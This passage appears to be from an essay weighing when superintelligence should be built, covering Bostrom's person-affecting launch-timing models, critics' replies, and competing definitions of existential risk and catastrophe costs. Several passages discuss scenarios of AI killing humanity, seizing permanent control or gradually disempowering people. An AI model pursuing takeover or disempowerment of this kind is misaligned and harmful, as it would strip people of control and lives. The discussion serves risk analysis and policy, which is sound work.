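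Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause in developing superintelligence could backfire. Work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes, or computing power might build up during the pause and make later progress more abrupt. He is least worried about a pause in which a leading developer uses up its own lead, since it ends when a competitor catches up. These dangers threaten both the survival of the species and the survival of the people now alive, but another threatens only the second. If a temporary ban became permanent, everyone now alive would die of old age, even though *Homo sapiens* might be perfectly safe.

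### Growth as well as longer lives

*The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones, treats AI as something people can run for a while and then switch off. In Bostrom's summary, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a utilitarian planner decides how long to run it. The planner's decision depends heavily on how quickly people stop benefiting from extra wealth.

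A simplified example shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year with a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in it. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, one common way of measuring the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c. After T years of running AI, c is e^(0.1T) and the chance that humanity is still there is e^(−0.01T), so the planner maximises

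e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T).

The best choice is to run the superintelligence for 40 years. People end up 55 times richer if they survive, but they have a 33 per cent chance of not surviving.

Now suppose the value of a year is 7 − 1/c. It is still 6 today, but extra wealth soon adds little and can never raise it above 7. The planner switches AI off after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent risk. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven.

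The value of longer lives has no such ceiling. By the same reasoning, an AI that made nobody richer but doubled everyone's remaining years would be worth a risk of up to 50 per cent. This helps to explain why Jones's planner tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. But that holds only if the planner prefers one life of 160 years to two successive lives of 80. If births make up for deaths, as they do for Growiec and Prettner's dynasty, reducing mortality loses most of its value and the tolerable risk falls again. A planner who cared only about the survival of the species would never switch the AI on, however rich it made people.

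### Life extension without AI

Bostrom's simplest model compares superintelligence with a world where medicine never does much about ageing. If medicine could give people 1,400 years without superintelligence, the condition for launching would become (1 − x) × 1,400 > 1,400, and no risk would be worth taking for a longer life.

Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough, or even the confident expectation of one, would change the answer. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to launch in fifty years. Most of them would still be alive then, and fewer people would die during those fifty years of safety work than would die in ten years at today's death rates. Lower mortality also lengthens the best pauses in his more elaborate models, but only modestly if people discount the future at 3 per cent a year, because they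 are still impatient for a better life.

One critic objected that he models the pace of safety work in great detail but never estimates how likely the breakthrough is. The objection is a good one, because a rough calculation shows that the highest acceptable risk depends heavily on that likelihood. If there is a 10 per cent chance that ordinary medicine will give people now alive 1,400 years, and they otherwise get the usual 40, life expectancy without superintelligence is 176 years and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 per cent to 87 per cent. If the chance of a breakthrough is 50 per cent, the acceptable risk falls to 49 per cent.

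Another critic wanted the money now going into AI to go into research on ageing. Someone else replied that humanity isn't good at turning money into medical progress on demand, and that AI was probably the better investment if the only goal was to end ageing. Neither had much evidence. The two options also overlap, since AI short of superintelligence could speed up medical research.

Several readers asked about cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died in the hope that later technology can revive them. Even a 5 per cent chance of being revived and living another 1,400 years would add 70 years to a person's life expectancy, without putting anyone else at risk. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would be a good reason to build superintelligence later. He thought the main obstacle to cryonics was social, since hardly anyone has signed up even though current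 methods may already work.

### Gambles that repeat

Suppose governments agreed to slow AI down only when a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. As one participant in an online argument pointed out, they would be accepting up to a 1 per cent risk of extinction to save a year. If people took a 1 per cent risk every year, humanity would have a 63 per cent chance of going extinct within a century.

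Another participant answered that people would face this choice only once, because after a successful launch those now alive would have their long lives and no reason to take the same gamble again. This is a good answer if superintelligence delivers everything at once, but not if each new technology offers a little more life for a little more risk. In the 60-year version of Bostrom's model, people accept a 30 per cent risk of extinction for an expected gain of two years. If five generations in turn took that gamble, each doing the best it could for the people then alive, the species would have a 17 per cent chance of surviving.

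The opposite worry is that superintelligence is never launched. One reader asked whether people who conclude today that it's best to wait three years will conclude the same next year and every year after that. In the model they won't, because the risk falls in the meantime and the remaining wait gets shorter. But Bostrom raises a more realistic version of the problem, in which the people who influence the decision are always fairly young and healthy. Waiting always suits them, and by the time they are old, a new group with the same interest has replaced them.

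### Who takes the risk

The best launch date varies from person to person. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk of catastrophe each year, an 85-year-old with a 10 per cent annual chance of dying should want an immediate launch at any risk up to about 48 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everybody. If she wants only a longer life from superintelligence, she should wait for as long as she stays that healthy.

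Bostrom notes that the sick and the poor also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. People in poor countries are younger on average, but they have fewer years left than people in rich ones. Many philosophers and economists think policy should give extra weight to people who are badly off, and doing so favours launching sooner.

That conclusion depends on when one asks who is badly off. Bostrom mostly looks at how people would fare without superintelligence, and by that measure the old and sick are worst off. If the launch kills everyone, the worst off of all who faced this choice will be the children, because they will have lived only five or ten years, far less than an 85-year-old. Someone who gives priority to those who end up with the least therefore has a strong reason to wait.

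Bostrom comes closest to this when he discusses the view he calls "full cup", that dying before about seventy is bad but living much longer adds little. He grants that this view would make the best wait significantly longer. He rejects it because people think little of very long lives mainly when they picture frailty and loneliness, which superintelligence would supposedly cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but a person can think an 81st year is well worth having and still think it worse to die at five than at 80.

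The averages also assume that everyone gets the benefits. If only one person in a hundred received the 1,400 years and the rest lived as before, the highest risk that raised average life expectancy would be 25 per cent, and ninety-nine people would be risking their lives for the benefit of one. Several critics added that some outcomes could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. The go/no-go model leaves out such outcomes, and including them would lower all its risk limits.

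One critic extended the point about fairness. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His simplest model therefore treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with 1,400 years of life for the survivors. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, yet it is far better for the species than the first, because about 240 million people would survive to continue it. The critic concluded that anyone who rejects the second option has even more reason to reject the first.

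Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random part of humanity might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to continue is not, even if the expected results are the same. He also said that a lottery which leaves some people dead and others alive for centuries creates an inequality that many would mind for its own sake. Both replies weaken the critic's conclusion by explaining why the second deal might be worse than its expected results alone would make it, but neither makes the first deal any better for the species.

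### What people want for others

Many of the paper's readers thought it had left out what people now alive want. Most parents want their children to outlive them, and plenty of people without children don't want the world to end. Bostrom discusses concern for other people, but only for those who already exist. He says grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, and that these wishes roughly cancel out. But there is no opposing wish to cancel the wish that there be people in 300 years.

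Even a weak wish of this kind makes a large difference. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, they would wait about 22 years instead of nine. The risk of extinction at launch would fall from 32 per cent to 16, and each person could still expect almost 700 more years of life.

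Not everyone agrees that most people have such a wish. Those who doubt it point to falling birth rates and how little governments spend on the distant future. Others point to climate policy and rules for storing nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom replied that governments don't follow any one theory, but come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. That is surely right, but as one of his critics answered, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

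Bostrom also said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting stance as correct or as his own considered view. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible and complicated ethics, and that it's useful for philosophers to work out what each part implies. He had planned a matching analysis from the impersonal perspective but left it for later because the paper was already long.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as merely the result of a calculation. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first, when the other half, on the impersonal side, may never appear or may come too late. Bostrom could answer that he published much of the other half in 2003. In the online discussion, he asked critics whether they would also condemn his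 earlier papers for considering only the impersonal side.

Bostrom and Haggstrom are each partly right on this point. The paper's subtitle refers to existing people, and Bostrom warns that his models don't support any particular policy. But "swift to harbor, slow to berth" sounds like advice to everybody, and a busy official could easily remember it and forget that it considers only existing people. Haggstrom, however, slightly overstates how reckless the paper's conclusions are when he says that some of the models favour launching at once with a 95 per cent risk of doom. In the basic timing model, this happens only if waiting would make AI no safer.

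He also objects on grounds of consent. He suspects that the average person would reject even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks it would be unacceptably paternalistic to push ahead because people are supposedly confused about their own interests. He doesn't demand that everyone on Earth agree, since that would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

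A vote would be fairer than leaving the decision to a few companies. It would also expose the conflict between young and old, because younger people could outvote those who have only a few years left. But only people now alive could take part. If they voted to accept a 32 per cent risk in return for several centuries of life each, they would have consented to the danger to themselves. Someone who thinks that possible people have no claims would say nobody else's consent was needed, but someone who values the species for its own sake would still object that a majority of one generation had gambled with something that didn't belong to it.

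## Whether "existential risk" should cover both losses

People who argue about when to build superintelligence usually call the danger an existential risk, whether they mean their own deaths or the end of the species. The standard definitions of the term concern the future that a catastrophe would take away, rather than either of these losses directly. Some disasters that kill nearly everyone therefore don't count as existential, and some events that kill nobody do.

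### From the human species to the value of the future

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). He gave the name "existential risks" to the worst of his six categories, dangers that are global in scope and "terminal" in intensity. These threaten all of humankind with death, or with permanent damage that would leave people little chance of the kind of life they want. Taken literally, the category includes ageing, which kills everyone who doesn't die of something else first, but his formal definition excludes it. That definition requires an adverse outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and intelligent life keeps its potential when one generation replaces another.

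In 2013 Bostrom revised his definition. An existential risk now had to threaten either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic destruction of ...". In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't list extinction separately because it would destroy that potential, and by "humanity" he means roughly what Bostrom means by "Earth-originating intelligent life".

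Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, starts from a simpler candidate definition, "the extinction of the human species", and raises two objections. The first is that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. If humans lasted as long as physics allowed, their end would not be a catastrophe anyone could have prevented, so only early extinction matters for decisions.

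Her other objection is that the boundary of the species doesn't matter in itself. Our descendants might evolve into a different species, or another kind of being, such as an AI, might take our place. From an impartial point of view, neither need be a catastrophe, provided the successors are intelligent and sentient (able to have experiences), the properties she thinks make humans special. An uninhabitable Earth would not be an existential catastrophe either if humans had thriving settlements on other planets. But if all life from Earth died out, an unrelated civilisation in another galaxy would not make up for it. She therefore arrives at the wording "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

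The first objection should persuade everybody, including people who care only about *Homo sapiens*, and adding the word "premature" answers it. The second is a moral argument. Frick could accept it if the successors had the capacities he values in humans. Agar, who thinks some experiences have value only for creatures like us, would reject it.

Greaves finds even the amended definition too narrow, because some futures without extinction seem about as bad as extinction. A nuclear war might leave a small population living at subsistence level forever. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world, or extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. To include these cases, she defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future.

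The word "expected" matters because hindsight gives odd results. Helping a stranger across the road changes the timing of later events, and so who is born. If one of those people became a permanent dictator a century later, the good deed would in hindsight be an existential catastrophe, even though it was harmless judged by the evidence at the time.

Expected value also helps to explain what "potential" means. Suppose a global dictatorship has a 1 per cent chance of falling. If humanity's potential is the best future that is still possible, the dictators have destroyed none of it, even though most of the future's expected value is gone. Greaves concludes that "potential" works in such definitions only if it means expected value, which makes her definition equivalent to Ord's.

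### The six cases under these definitions

The table applies the definitions to the six cases, two of them in more than one version. It assumes that the outcome is known, that conscious successors can have lives as good as ours, and that a long future would be good.

| What happens | People now alive | Does the human species end? | Does intelligent, sentient life end early? | Is long-term potential lost? |
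|---|---|---|---|---|
| A war kills 99 per cent, and the survivors' descendants recover | Nearly all killed | No | No | No |
| Generations replace one another | All die in time | No | No | No |
| A catastrophe kills everyone outside a shelter, and those inside repopulate the Earth | Nearly all killed | No | No | No |
| A last generation has no children | All die in time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans hand over peacefully to conscious, happy AIs | All die in time | Yes | No | No |
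| AIs kill everyone, then build a conscious, happy civilisation | All killed | Yes | No | No |
| AIs kill everyone, and nothing conscious ever follows | All killed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence arrives safely after a fifty-year delay | About half die waiting | No | No | No |
| A ban on superintelligence lasts for ever | All die in time | No | No | Perhaps |

The last column matches neither the deaths of people now alive nor the end of the species. A war that kills 7.92 billion people gets a "no", and so does a massacre by AIs that ends the species. The childless last generation gets a "yes", although nobody dies early.

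The "perhaps" in the bottom row comes from Bostrom's view of human enhancement. In a passage that Cremer and Kemp (2024) quote in *Democratising Risk*, he writes that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe. A ban that did this could therefore qualify, but because it would deny all later generations a better kind of life, and the deaths from old age of everyone now alive would add very little.

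ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to weaponise anthrax, hoped to kill everyone except its own few thousand members. If it had succeeded and the members' descendants had built a good civilisation, almost everyone alive at the time would have died without an existential catastrophe.

Uncertainty makes some of these verdicts less clear. The shelter for 4,000 people had a 50 per cent chance of repopulating the Earth, so a catastrophe that killed everyone outside it would destroy just over half the expected value of the future. Greaves says that a "large fraction" might mean 90 per cent but that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. The same catastrophe, with the same number of deaths, is therefore existential if the threshold is 50 per cent but not if it is 90 per cent.

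### The same definition with different values

Greaves's definition can be written as a formula. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

V₀ − V(C) > α × [V₀ − V(X)],

where V₀ is the expected value of how things will go, V(C) is what it would be if C happened, V(X) is what it would be if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly, and α is the large fraction. V(C) has to reflect what C would cause, not what it would reveal. If people discovered that a dictatorship was permanent, the discovery would be terrible news, but the catastrophe would have happened when the dictators took over.

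Most writers on existential risk include the value of all future lives in such a calculation, but somebody with a person-affecting view can include only the years left to people now alive. Bostrom's 2026 paper supplies some figures for this. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without a cure for ageing and 1,400 with one, and the chance of a cure is 50 per cent. They can then expect 720 years each. If a cure became permanently impossible, they would lose 680 of those years, or 94 per cent. The other column counts lives, using Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion still to come.

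| Event | Share lost, counting years left to people now alive | Share lost, counting all present and future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies at once | 100% | 100% |
| A war kills 99 per cent, followed by full recovery | 99% | Less than 0.002% |
| A cure for ageing becomes permanently impossible | 94% | Little or none |
| A last generation has no children | None | More than 99.99% |

With α at 90 per cent, the two columns match only for the event in which everyone dies at once. The war and the loss of the cure are existential catastrophes on the person-affecting count and the childless generation isn't, while the other count reverses these results. So a definition based on value can cover either loss, depending on whose lives its user counts. Two people who accept Greaves's formula could agree on every fact about the world and still disagree about which events are existential catastrophes.

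Greaves notes that premature extinction may not seem enormously bad to people who hold person-affecting views, who care much more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness, or who think humans do more harm to animals than good to themselves. Many of them would still regard a permanent global tyranny as a disaster on the largest scale. She suggests that they would need a benchmark other than extinction, but leaves open what it should be.

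### What the people now alive would pay for

The distinction between the two losses matters little in practice when the same measures prevent both, as they often do. A vaccine that stops an engineered disease protects the people who would catch it and everyone who might descend from them. Preventing disasters that fall short of extinction also helps protect the species. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war would be unlikely to end the species directly but would leave the survivors much less able to deal with the next danger.

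Shulman and Thornley ask how much prevention a government could justify without counting future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, they put the risk at 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. Since the world will have fewer than nine billion people until 2035, a catastrophe in the next decade would kill at least five people in nine. The average American therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe during that decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

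They then list measures that the United States could take, such as developing prototype vaccines, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and funding AI safety research. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes like this:

1. The cut saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
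2. The US Department of Transportation values a life at between $7 million and $16.5 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. At $7 million each, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit comes only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
4. About 80 per cent of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

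So the package is worth buying for their sake alone. The figures are also deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that cut, a life valued at $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

The argument's weak point is the size of the cut in risk. To defend it, they ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and say that the measures would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This illustrates the estimate but adds no evidence for it. Still, the package doesn't have to cut risk by the full 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. On their cautious figures, the benefits to Americans now alive match the cost at about 0.08 points, roughly a twenty-fifth of the decade's risk.

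In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) asks a similar question on behalf of donors and counts only extinction. The 7.6 billion people alive when he wrote had an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If they all died at once, they would lose about 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century, spread evenly, and supposes that spending a billion dollars in a year would remove a hundredth of that year's risk. With these round numbers, a billion dollars buys 247,000 years of life at about $4,000 each.

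Lewis's own model uses uncertain inputs and gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200. The mean probably makes prevention look too expensive. It seems to average the cost per year over many simulated outcomes, so a few outcomes in which the money achieves almost nothing raise it a lot. For someone who wants to save as many years as possible, the relevant figure is the expected number of years saved. Lewis puts this at 330,000 for a billion dollars, or about $3,000 a year.

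Either figure compares well with what rich countries spend on health. Britain's recommended limit for new treatments is £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life. But if a malaria net programme saves a child for $5,000 and the child lives another sixty years, each year costs about $80. Lewis concludes that someone with a person-affecting view should regard reducing the risk of extinction as a good buy but probably not the best one. If the risk is 10 per cent a century and a billion dollars would still remove a hundredth of it, Lewis's costs fall by a factor of ten. He also mentions, but doesn't count, the possibility that some survivors might live extremely long lives. If each person had 720 years left instead of 32.5, the cost would fall by another factor of 22.

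His estimate is for money spent now. If only people alive today count, the same billion dollars is worth less in ten years, because some of them will have died and the people born since don't count. A person-affecting view that includes everyone who will exist whatever we do doesn't have this short horizon. On that view, planting a bomb with a timer set for a thousand years is wrong because it will kill whoever is there.

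Shulman and Thornley go further than Lewis and argue that a government guided by the interests of its present citizens would remove most of the existential risk that a longtermist government would remove. One reason is that each safety measure makes the others less useful. They imagine a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and monitoring waste water would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point. After a government has funded every measure whose benefits to living people justify the cost, there may not be much left worth funding for the sake of future people.

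That is a good reason not to worry much about terminology when discussing vaccines, but a weaker one when discussing shelters, which save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments pay for shelters only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. At $5 a year each, Americans would contribute $1.65 billion a year, enough for extensive refuges. But people can only make that choice if somebody tells them that the money is for the survival of civilisation and is very unlikely to save them or their children.

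### One estimate, three meanings

Using one term also leads to mistakes about what estimates measure. Ord's 10 per cent for AI is an estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe, meaning the loss of humanity's potential. Shulman and Thornley add it to their total as if it were the chance that AI kills at least five billion people. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who tells readers that he may use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably, reports it as the chance of extinction. These are three different events. AI could take permanent control while most people lived on, which would be an existential catastrophe without five billion deaths or extinction. Or it could kill six billion people and then lose to the survivors, which would not be extinction and might not be an existential catastrophe.

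If only half of the AI catastrophes that Ord has in mind would kill five billion people, the 17 per cent risk of a global catastrophe falls to about 12.5 per cent. Shulman and Thornley's package would probably still pass their test, since they assume only a small cut in the risk. But their estimate of the average American's chance of dying would be more than a third too high, unless deaths from lesser pandemics, which they leave out, made up the difference.

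Surveys of experts have the same problem when they combine several outcomes in one question. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. The answers don't show how many researchers expected people to die.

Counting only deaths can also change priorities. Ord puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's potential this century at 10 per cent, a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war. But he puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5 per cent. If such a war would kill five billion of eight billion people, the average person alive at the time has about a 3 per cent chance of dying in one. If an AI catastrophe would kill half of humanity on average, as Greenblatt guesses for takeovers, the same person's chance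 of dying from AI is 5 per cent. By this measure AI is less than twice as dangerous as nuclear war, so a government that aims only to prevent deaths should spend far more on preventing nuclear war than Ord's figures for existential risk would suggest.

### Asking about each outcome separately

Forecasters can separate the outcomes without much trouble. Shulman and Thornley report a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, in which the median estimates were a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100 and a 2 per cent chance that one would cause human extinction. These estimates were guesses and are now old, but the participants treated the two events as different. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a lower threshold, a fall of at least 10 per cent in the world's population within five years. When Shulman and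 Thornley wrote, its forecasts implied a 7.6 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would cause such a fall by 2100.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the danger from AI in a similar way. They consider three possible endpoints:

- Human extinction, when no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive.
- Irreversible collapse, when people survive but permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation.
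- Permanent disempowerment, when people survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose any real influence over where civilisation is going.

A disaster that killed billions would not be any of the three endpoints if the survivors could rebuild and remained in charge. Evidence for one outcome also doesn't establish another. Someone who argues that AI could wreck the world's institutions still has to explain how it would kill the people who depend on them least. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish the end of the species from the loss of humanity's potential. They class extinction as existential only on the assumption that no successors would carry on what we value.

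They split the total risk into two parts. One is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it leads to one of the endpoints. The other is the chance of reaching an endpoint without such a catastrophe, for instance if people gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they can't take them back. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, one catastrophe in ten leads to an endpoint, and the chance of a gradual loss of control is 2 per cent. The existential risk is then 1 + 2 = 3 per cent. If a catastrophe would kill half of humanity, the average person's chance of dying in one is 5 per cent.

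| Policy | Existential risk | Average person's chance of dying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% |
| Halve the chance of a catastrophe | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Prevent the gradual loss of control | 1% | 5% |

Someone who saw only the middle column would choose to prevent the gradual loss of control, and might not realise that this saves nobody's life. A reader who cares about the people now alive also needs the last column, which the three endpoints don't supply. For that reader, the scheme of Sienicki and Sienicki should also include the share of people a catastrophe is expected to kill.

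Cremer and Kemp want to go further and separate the study of how extinction and other catastrophes could happen from any view about why these would be bad. They would leave that question to extinction ethics, the study of what is good or bad about human extinction, and existential ethics, the study of what is good or bad about different forms of society. They object that the usual definitions rest on a set of beliefs that few people share, namely that it would be good for humans to become something greater, that more happy lives make a better world, and that the far future matters most.

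Cremer and Kemp's best example comes from Bostrom's 2013 paper, which counts failing to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, if humans lived fairly and sustainably for another billion years without much new technology, the result would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp are surely right that most people would find this strange. They admit, though, that nobody knows how many people would accept the beliefs behind it. The survey they cite covered 760 members of a transhumanist association in 2007, 90 per cent of them men, so it doesn't show what people outside the association think.

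Researchers can and should estimate the probability that a pandemic kills everyone without judging how bad that would be, but they rely on values when they choose which probabilities to estimate. Someone who studies only extinction has chosen to leave out a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and to leave the hundred thousand deaths a day from old age to another field. Greaves points out that people discuss existential catastrophes because they would be so bad, and she isn't convinced that the definition should avoid all mention of value. She suggests keeping the broad term for the moral discussion and letting that discussion prompt separate studies of particular events, in plainer language. In practice, this is close to what Cremer and Kemp want. She has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is the wrong word for catastrophes in which nothing ceases to exist, and keeps it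 mainly because everyone else in the field uses it.

### When the public hears "everyone dies"

Outside the field, people mostly hear about extinction. In 2023 many leading technologists signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Most people Coleman and colleagues surveyed pictured extinction as a catastrophe that kills everyone. They could naturally read the statement as a warning about their own lives.

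Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, writes that some of the people most concerned about AI have shifted their focus over the past few years from extinction towards dangers such as a small group using AI to seize extreme power. She is not sure the shift is justified, because extinction clearly affects the future for ever, whereas the effects of most other events fade. She also suspects that one motive is social, because many potential allies worry about concentrated power but find extinction hard to believe in.

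In the discussion below her post, the philosopher William MacAskill treated AI safety as a question of who guides the future, writing that it "isn't about preventing 'extinction' in the relevant sense". He expects the human species to survive in most futures where AI takes control, and put the chance that it would last beyond 2100 at more than 50 per cent, perhaps 80 per cent or higher. He also expects the AIs to spread to the stars whether or not humans survive. He estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that something happens by 2100 to stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, but a more than 50 per cent chance of an event that matters for the long-term value of civilisation.

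None of this shows how likely the people now alive are to survive. The species needs only a few thousand people to continue, and MacAskill's argument that AIs could easily spare the resources to keep some humans would hold even if they kept people only in a small reserve. If a takeover killed 95 per cent of humanity, 400 million people would be left, and his prediction about the species would be correct.

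The confusion can do harm in two ways. A member of the public who hears "extinction" and later learns that many experts expect humans to survive a takeover may decide that the experts were exaggerating, when they were worried about a permanent loss of control. A researcher used to thinking about humanity's potential may come to treat billions of deaths as a lesser matter. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst wars and plagues so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He added that they were tragic for the people affected, but governments are accountable to those people.

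The confusion also affects consent. Voters who hear that a measure reduces existential risk will probably assume that it makes them safer. Better disease surveillance would do so, but the shelter in the earlier example would save only two people in expectation while halving the risk of extinction. Taxpayers who knew both figures might still decide to build it.
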